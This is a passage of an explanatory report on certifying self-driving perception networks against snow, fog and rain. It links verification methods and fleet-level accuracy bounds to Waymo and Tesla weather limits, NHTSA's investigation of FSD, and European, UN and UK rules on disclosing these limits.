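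Agnihotri and colleagues used only level 3 because they judged level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the task. Their result therefore can't be used to tell whether real snow twice as heavy corresponds to level 4, level 5 or no level on the scale.

The poor result for fog may not apply to the fog certificates, because it comes from a different fog simulation. ImageNet-C adds a random cloud pattern to the picture without regard to distance, so a nearby cyclist fades as much as a distant one. The formula behind the worked fog certificate does account for distance. It could correlate with real fog better or worse than the ImageNet-C version, and running the same experiment on it would show which.

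### Reading the severity from a picture

Even a well-calibrated limit is of little use on the road if the car can't tell how severe the current snow is. Aher tested a network on this task. It estimates a "health index" between 0 and 1 for the camera, using videos from ten short drives in Michigan with 12 kinds of disturbance at five levels.

For snow, the correlation between the estimate and the correct value was 0.29, and the estimates barely changed from the mildest level to the strongest. The correlation was 0.64 for rain and 0.77 for underexposure. The snow result comes from 50 clips. If the clips were independent, the 95% range for the correlation would be about 0.01 to 0.53, but they show only ten scenes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

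Aher computes the correct value from the severity that the program applied, not from a measurement, so the test shows only whether a network can recover the program's setting. The recordings come from two sunny or cloudy days in April, and all the snow is artificial. The poor result may be due to this particular baseline, which also failed on sensor noise and defocus. But the network may also have failed to tell the five levels apart because the program didn't draw clearly different snowfalls.

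### What a single number omits

Even if all these problems were solved and severity were defined as the share of light that falling snow blocks over 100 m, two scenes with the same severity could differ in nearly everything that matters to a perception model.

The car's speed changes the streaks. Snowflakes fall at roughly 1 m per second, so during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a flake moves about 1 cm past a parked car. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the flake moves 28 cm towards the windscreen in the same time. Crosswind adds a sideways component, and gusts change it from one second to the next.

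The appearance of snow in an image also depends on lighting. During the day, flakes dim the scene behind them and appear as dark specks. At night, headlights make the nearest flakes the brightest objects in the image, and the same snowfall appears as white streaks.

Slush on the lens and snow on the road build up over time, so they depend on how long it has been snowing, how cold it is and when the road was last ploughed. Light snow can bury the lane markings overnight, while heavy snow may leave them visible if the road is warm. In the *SnowyLane* simulation, all three classes had the same range of snowfall rates, so the drop in SCNN's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.75 is more plausibly due to the snow on the ground.

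The effects can also occur together, and proving a network safe against each one alone doesn't prove it safe against the combination. A network may recognise a pedestrian through dense flakes alone and through a smeared lens alone, but miss her when both occur. Korzh and colleagues likewise certified far fewer images when brightness, contrast and position varied together.

### Why a box of ranges is the wrong shape

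The usual remedy is to give each effect its own parameter and range. With three parameters, the ranges form a box, and the certificate covers every combination inside it. In an invented example, the box covers snowfall from 0 to 3 mm of meltwater per hour, visibility from 200 m to 10 km, and up to half of the lane markings hidden.

| Snowfall (mm/h) | Visibility | Markings hidden | In the box? | Does it occur? |
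|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 km | 10% | yes | yes, a light shower |
| 3 | 300 m | 50% | yes | yes, a snowstorm |
| 3 | 10 km | 0% | yes | practically never |
| 0 | 10 km | 100% | no | yes, the sunny morning after |

The third row shows air full of flakes but perfectly clear mountains on the horizon, which snow falling at 3 mm of water an hour would hide. If the network fails on this image, the whole box can't be certified, and the engineer has to shrink it. Lowering the maximum snowfall rate would then exclude the realistic snowstorm in the second row because of a failure in weather that never happens.

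The fourth row is an ordinary winter scene that the box leaves out. Raising the limit for hidden markings to 100% would include it, but also the storm on a completely buried road. The network may well fail there, and if it did, the sunny morning could not be certified either.

A box that sets separate ranges for snowfall and loss of visibility can consist mostly of combinations that never occur. For example, if both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1 in real snow, the possible combinations form a narrow band along the diagonal of a square. The band's area is 1 − 0.9², or 19% of the square, so the other 81% of the box is unrealistic.

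A verifier can exclude unrealistic combinations of parameters if it accepts constraints that link them. In a program such as Marabou, limiting the difference between two parameters to 0.1 adds two linear constraints. Randomized smoothing can do something similar when severities add, by drawing correlated samples of snowfall and visibility loss, which stretches the certified region along the diagonal. Both approaches require data on how the parameters vary together in real weather, collected by recording snowfall, visibility and road cover at the same place over many winters. Limits fitted to dry snow in one region may be wrong for wet snow in another.

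Engineers could also divide the box into small cells and certify each one separately. Ten steps per parameter would give 1,000 cells, 280 of which contain some of the band. A failure on the buried road in a storm would then prevent certification of the cells around it, but the cells for the sunny morning would remain certified.

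## Telling users about weather limits, today and with certified regions

If a company expressed severity in physical units, it could tell its customers how much fog or snow its cars can handle, as Hao and colleagues wanted. Robotaxi riders currently get much less information, often only a notice that the service has stopped.

### Waymo's winter preparations

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps towards driverless taxis that can handle snow. Engineers first sort winter conditions into separate problems, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to patches of ice. Next, they build one driving system for all cities, with heated, self-cleaning sensors. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and slows the car when grip is poor. They then test the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation.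 In the last step, Waymo opens a service "with clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". The article doesn't specify what snowfall or visibility would stop a car.

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. Even 100,000 miles (161,000 km) would be only about a quarter of the accident-free distance needed, by the earlier calculation, to show that snow doesn't raise Waymo's accident rate. Waymo also has evidence from simulation and closed courses, but gives no pass rates.

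Waymo drove more miles the following winter, and in March 2026 it released footage from six locations. Hunt (2026) notes that the car in Philadelphia drove along a freshly ploughed street, while those in New York, Denver and Detroit met tougher conditions. Denver's winter was warm and dry. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) quotes Waymo's response that heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast had tested the system instead, and that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns. This is a fair point about the software, but ploughing and road closures differ from place to place, and Waymo told Hunt that it was still learning how each city responds to snow.

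### Pauses for ice and floods

In January 2026, forecasters expected up to an inch of ice in Atlanta, and officials asked drivers to stay off the roads. The day before the ice storm warning took effect, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked robotaxi companies about their plans (*Robotaxis are all over Atlanta*, 2026). Waymo had made no changes yet, but it promised to adjust its operations to the conditions and told riders to check the app. May Mobility, whose minivans carry a standby operator, said it would monitor the roads and, if needed, suspend service until it believed it was safe to resume. Neither company said how much ice would stop its cars.

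Flooding caused more trouble than ice. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in six American cities in May after its cars drove on flooded roads. One car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened their weather limits while it worked on further software safeguards. Service in San Antonio did not resume until September, after updates that included floodwater detection. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to all riders in October.

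The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when several cars stalled in heavy rain and Waymo paused service for a day. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) quotes the app's message, "we're paused for now due to weather". Service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Five days later, Waymo paused again, this time before the storm arrived. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists Waymo's reasons as severe storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories.

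These messages are clear about the present, but they don't help a rider judge whether a car will come in a few days. They also show that a weather decision may depend little on the kind of perception that researchers have certified. A proof that a network recognises cars through falling rain doesn't show that it recognises deep water on the road, let alone that the car can drive through it.

### Open for rides in Denver, still testing in snow

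Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, at first for selected riders (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). By November it had 60 vehicles there, in an area of 50 square miles, but according to the Los Angeles Times it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions. Waymo's four steps place validation before service, so offering rides during this testing is consistent with them only if the guidelines keep the Denver taxis off the road in snow for which Waymo has not yet validated them. None of these reports gives the threshold for taking the taxis off the road.

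*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo started testing without a driver in Detroit in October. The first riders will be employees, and there is no date for the public. Waymo will publish a map of the service area before it opens, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (Arizona Daily Star, 2026). Such a map shows anyone whether a street is inside the limit, but nothing comparable exists for weather.

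Robotaxis are coming to more snowy cities. Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, reports that experts think the difficulties with snow can be overcome with more training data and time. Tesla has also brought robotaxis to Detroit. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) contrasts their camera-only design with Waymo's cameras, radar and lidar.

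### Tesla and the driver who has to take over

A robotaxi company can decide for its riders when fog is too thick to drive in. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, leaves that decision partly to the driver, who has to watch the road and take over when the system reaches its limits. So the driver needs to know those limits in advance and get a warning early enough to act on it.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has been investigating since October 2024 whether drivers get that warning. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect what was impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla had since begun to update the part of the system that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the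 update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect the degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that it covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage, and was still under way in October.

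NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, covers much of what a good weather report would need. The agency asks for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with parameters such as visibility range or fog density. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long recognition takes, and how long the driver then has before the system disengages. Tesla must also list every way it informs consumers about these limits and assess how well their expectations match what the system can do.

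Before the last request, Tesla had written on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had written that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

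Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The release notes for its next major version, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water, but give no visibility or water depth that a driver could compare with the view through the windscreen.

### What makers have to state by law

European and UN rules already oblige makers to describe weather limits, though mostly to the authorities.

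EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including its environmental limits, to the approval authority, and the vehicle must detect when it is about to leave that domain. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual for owners, occupants, transport operators and national authorities. The manual must include the environmental conditions necessary for safe operation, and the regulation's example is the absence of snow. An entry of just "no snow" would be easy to understand, but it would not specify how much snowfall counts.

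UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop watching the road. The maker must declare a detection distance in metres, at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The maker must also describe how the system detects and compensates for weather that shortens this distance, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. This information again goes to the approval authority and its technical experts. In the densest fog in the Japanese weather chamber, lidar first detected a human figure at 13 m, so a driver told of a declared 46 m would also need to know the distance for fog.

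Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be approved as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its maker intends it for, which can include weather. A new offence of marketing a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself is more relevant to the public. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

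Colorado requires far less. City officials told Denver's council that Waymo had certified its technology as safe by checking a box, without input from any public official. According to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, the city can't require Waymo to share data, and that would include data on how its taxis perform in snow.

None of these laws requires a proof over a continuous range of weather. If a maker offered a certificate as evidence, someone would still have to turn it into a document its readers can use.

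### What a certified report would contain

The sample below is written for an engineer. Its results are invented, except for the 186 m limit, which comes from the earlier worked example for uniform fog. We can't give a similar sample for snow because no snow certificate exists to base it on.

| Entry | Sample for an engineer |
|---|---|
| Weather effect | uniform fog in daylight, computed from the fog formula with the distance of every pixel |
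| Physical unit | meteorological optical range, in metres |
| Range | from clear air down to 186 m (attenuation up to 0.0161 per metre) |
| Model version | classifier 4.2, smoothed with random fog of mean density 0.01 per metre |
| Sensors | front camera, with distances from lidar |
| Output certified | class of the nearest road user in the car's lane, up to 60 m away |
| Frames covered | 9,120 of 10,000 correct and certified over the full range; 140 wrong at some tested density; 740 undecided |
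| Pedestrians only | 840 of 1,000 correct and certified |
| Confidence | risk of one in a million per certificate; true share of such frames at least 90.7%, with 95% confidence |
| Exclusions | night, patchy fog, rain, snow, wet or dirty lens, standing water; position and speed of the road user; any difference between the formula and real fog |

The confidence entry has two parts because there are two separate risks. Random sampling inside the smoothed classifier may produce an invalid certificate, and the 10,000 frames may happen to be unusually easy. To make the calculation for the second risk valid, the engineer would take each frame from a separate drive, so that the frames are nearly independent.

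Changing the model version would void the whole table. Tesla's November release, for example, replaced the part of the network that processes camera images, and a certificate for the older network would not apply to the new one. Recertifying 10,000 frames with 100,000 samples each takes a billion runs of the classifier. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per run, that is 116 days on one processor, or a little over a day on a hundred.

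The distance of 60 m matters as much as the visibility. At a visibility of 186 m, an object 60 m away keeps 38% of its contrast and one 150 m away keeps only 9%, so a certificate for near objects can't be extended to distant ones. A car that relies on recognising a pedestrian at 60 m must also be able to stop within that distance. By the stopping formula from the stop-sign example, a car on a wet road needs 54 m to stop from 50 km/h and 74 m from 60 km/h.

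A fleet operator has little use for smoothing parameters and needs a rule instead. The 233 m in this sample includes an allowance for errors in measuring the fog:

> Daylight trips in fog may start only if every visibility reading along the route is at least 233 m. The car may not exceed 50 km/h. If a reading falls below 233 m during a trip, the car must stop at the next safe place. This rule does not cover darkness, rain, snow, floods or a wet lens, which have their own rules. It expires with software version 4.2.

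The certificate alone can't justify this rule. Someone at the company has to decide that 840 certified frames out of 1,000 with pedestrians are enough, given whatever road tests, radar and tracking add, and should sign for that decision. The wording for a rider can be shorter still:

> Fog may delay you this morning. Our cars stop when visibility falls below 233 m, a little more than the length of two football pitches. Visibility is now 400 m and falling. If your car has to stop on the way, it will pull over at a safe place and we will arrange another ride.

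A rider can check this message by looking out of the window, and can take the train instead. The message doesn't include a percentage or the word "certified", because neither would change what a sensible rider does.

### From one image to a whole trip

A certified radius applies to a single image. A 20-minute trip at 20 frames per second produces 24,000 images, each with its own radius, and the car can't compute these radii before it sets out.

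If the trip resembles the sample report, about 2,100 of its frames, totaling 106 seconds, will lack a certificate for the full range. A tracker could bridge these frames if they were isolated but not if they came in long runs, and the share of frames alone doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A better figure for a trip is its longest gap. The engineer could certify recorded drives frame by frame and count how many had no gap longer than, say, half a second. If 299 independent drives all met this condition, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of similar trips would too. With 100,000 samples per frame and 10 milliseconds per run, this would take a thousand processors 83 days. Certifying two frames per second instead of twenty would reduce the time to about eight days, but could miss gaps shorter than half a second.

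Fog that thickens or thins out along the way adds no further gaps, as long as it stays within the certified limit.

### The clear image that the car does not have

The fog certificate starts from a clear image and guarantees the answer for all foggier versions of it. A car in fog has only the foggy version, so it can't compute the clear image's radius and therefore can't tell whether the scene in front of it belongs to the 91.2%.

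The car could run the calculation on the foggy image instead. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this guarantees that the answer will stay the same if the fog thickens by another 0.0161 per metre. That would help a car driving into a fog bank, but it doesn't show whether the present answer matches the one in clear air.

For uniform fog, the connection can be worked out backwards. Let α be the density of the fog already in the image, and let qA and qB be the vote shares that the smoothed classifier measures on this foggy image. For the clear image, random densities below α would also count, and the car has no information about the network's answers there. They make up a share 1 − exp(−λα) of all draws. In the worst case, every one of them goes to the runner-up. The leading class then still wins on the clear image as long as

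exp(−λα)·qA > exp(−λα)·qB + 1 − exp(−λα)

or, solved for α,

α < ln(1 + qA − qB)/λ

With a mean density of 0.01 per metre (λ = 100) and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the backward limit is 0.0059 per metre, a visibility of about 510 m. A unanimous vote lowers that visibility only to 432 m, while an ordinary 0.9 to 0.1 vote in the forward direction reaches 186 m. The backward version is much weaker because the classifier can add fog to an image but can't remove it. The backward version would also need thousands of runs per frame while the car is moving.

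Stored clear images of every street along the route would not show today's pedestrians, so the fleet has to rely on statistics. If the foggy scenes are ordinary clear scenes with fog added, about 91.2% of them come from clear images with a valid certificate. That assumption can easily fail, because on foggy mornings there may be more commuters and fewer children on the road than in the recorded drives, or drivers may keep different distances.

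### Measuring the fog outside

Even with a perfect certificate, the car has to know how thick the fog is. Suppose its instrument can overstate visibility, but the true value is always at least 80% of the reading. A reading of 200 m may then mean only 160 m, which is outside the certified range. To be sure of 186 m, the car needs a reading of at least

186 / 0.8 = 232.5 m

which rounds up to the 233 m in the operator's rule. The margin has a price. On days when the instrument is exact, the fleet stops at 233 m although its certificate runs to 186 m, and so gives up about a fifth of the certified range of densities.

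The 80% is itself a measurement, and if it held for 99% of readings, a car could enter fog beyond its limit on up to one reading in a hundred. The report should state this alongside the other risks. An instrument separate from the camera would be better for estimating visibility, because a smear on the lens could spoil both the picture and the estimate.

A correct reading may also be out of date. If readings are averaged over ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in that time, far enough to enter a fog bank before the reading falls. Readings from cars ahead could partly make up for this delay, and Waymo already describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that shares data with the rest of the fleet. Snow is even harder to measure. The network Aher trained to judge the state of a camera image could hardly tell mild simulated snow from severe.

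### A guarantee for the whole fleet

An operator with thousands of cars may care more about how much accuracy the fleet loses in a foggy month than about any one frame. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on this kind of loss, which comes closer than any of the other certificates to a statement about a fleet.

They compare two collections of images, one original and one altered. Their Theorem 1 limits the difference in average accuracy:

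|accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered images| ≤ ψ(ε)

Here ε is the average severity of the change over all images, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, so some images may change a lot and others not at all. The accuracy is for a randomized model, which applies one random change of the same type to each image before classifying it.

Like other smoothing proofs, this one relies on the overlap between random distributions. For each image, the function ψ limits how much probability the fog already present can shift, and the expected accuracy on that image can't change by more than this limit. Because ψ flattens out as severity grows, the average of these limits is never larger than the limit for the average severity, so the operator needs only the average severity to describe the weather.

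Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 pictures with shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. They mention weather as a reason for studying such changes but did not certify any weather effect. Their main condition is that severities add, and uniform fog meets it. For random fog with an exponential distribution, the overlap calculation from the worked certificate gives

ψ(ε) = 1 − exp(−λε)

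The table applies this to an invented fleet whose randomized model is right on 95% of clear images, again with λ = 100.

| Average added fog (per metre) | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4.9 points | 90.1% |
| 0.001 | 9.5 points | 85.5% |
| 0.005 | 39.3 points | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 63.2 points | 31.8% |

This form avoids two of the obstacles, because it applies to many images from the start and doesn't require recovering the clear version of a foggy scene. It also takes little compute, because the car runs the network once per frame, and certifying the whole collection takes roughly as many samples as ordinary smoothing needs for one image. If the next winter is foggier, the operator can put the new average into the formula without changing the network.

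However, the average can hide serious failures in fog. Suppose a tenth of the frames have fog of density 0.01 per metre, which gives a visibility of 300 m, and the rest are clear. The average density is 0.001 per metre, so the operator can claim an accuracy of at least 85.5% for the fleet. A model that was right on 95% of the clear frames and none of the foggy ones would also score 85.5%. For the foggy frames alone, the theorem guarantees at least 31.8%, which rules out such a model. Operators should therefore publish a separate figure for each band of visibility, even though these figures look worse.

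The theorem also assumes that each foggy scene is one of the original scenes with fog added and the same correct label. A winter with fewer cyclists and more snowploughs breaks this assumption. If even a small share of the images contains something the transformation can't produce, such as slush on the lens, the average distance becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The operator would have to set those images aside and count them as possible failures.

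### "70% certified" and "70% safe"

Yuan and colleagues certified the steering decision in heavy simulated rain for 70.9% of their images. This doesn't mean that a trip has a 70% chance of being safe or a 30% chance of ending in a crash, though it would be natural to read the figure either way.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frames, a verifier certifies 700, a search finds real failures in 40 of the others, and 260 stay undecided. The network therefore withstands all the modelled rain on between 70% and 96% of the frames. A more precise verifier might raise the certified share to 85% without any change to the car. Reading "70% certified" as a probability of safety can therefore make a good network look terrible.

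It can also make a bad one look good if the developer counts outputs that are stable but wrong. The percentage depends on the range of weather as well. The same steering network reached 97.5% in light rain, and a company that advertised this figure would seem to outperform a rival that published 70% for a downpour.

The percentage of frames certified also doesn't measure danger, since most frames show an empty road or a distant car. If one frame in a hundred shows a pedestrian in the lane, a network could be certified on 99% of all frames and on none of the frames with a pedestrian. The sample report lists pedestrians separately for this reason, and a safety engineer should look first at the 84% for pedestrians.
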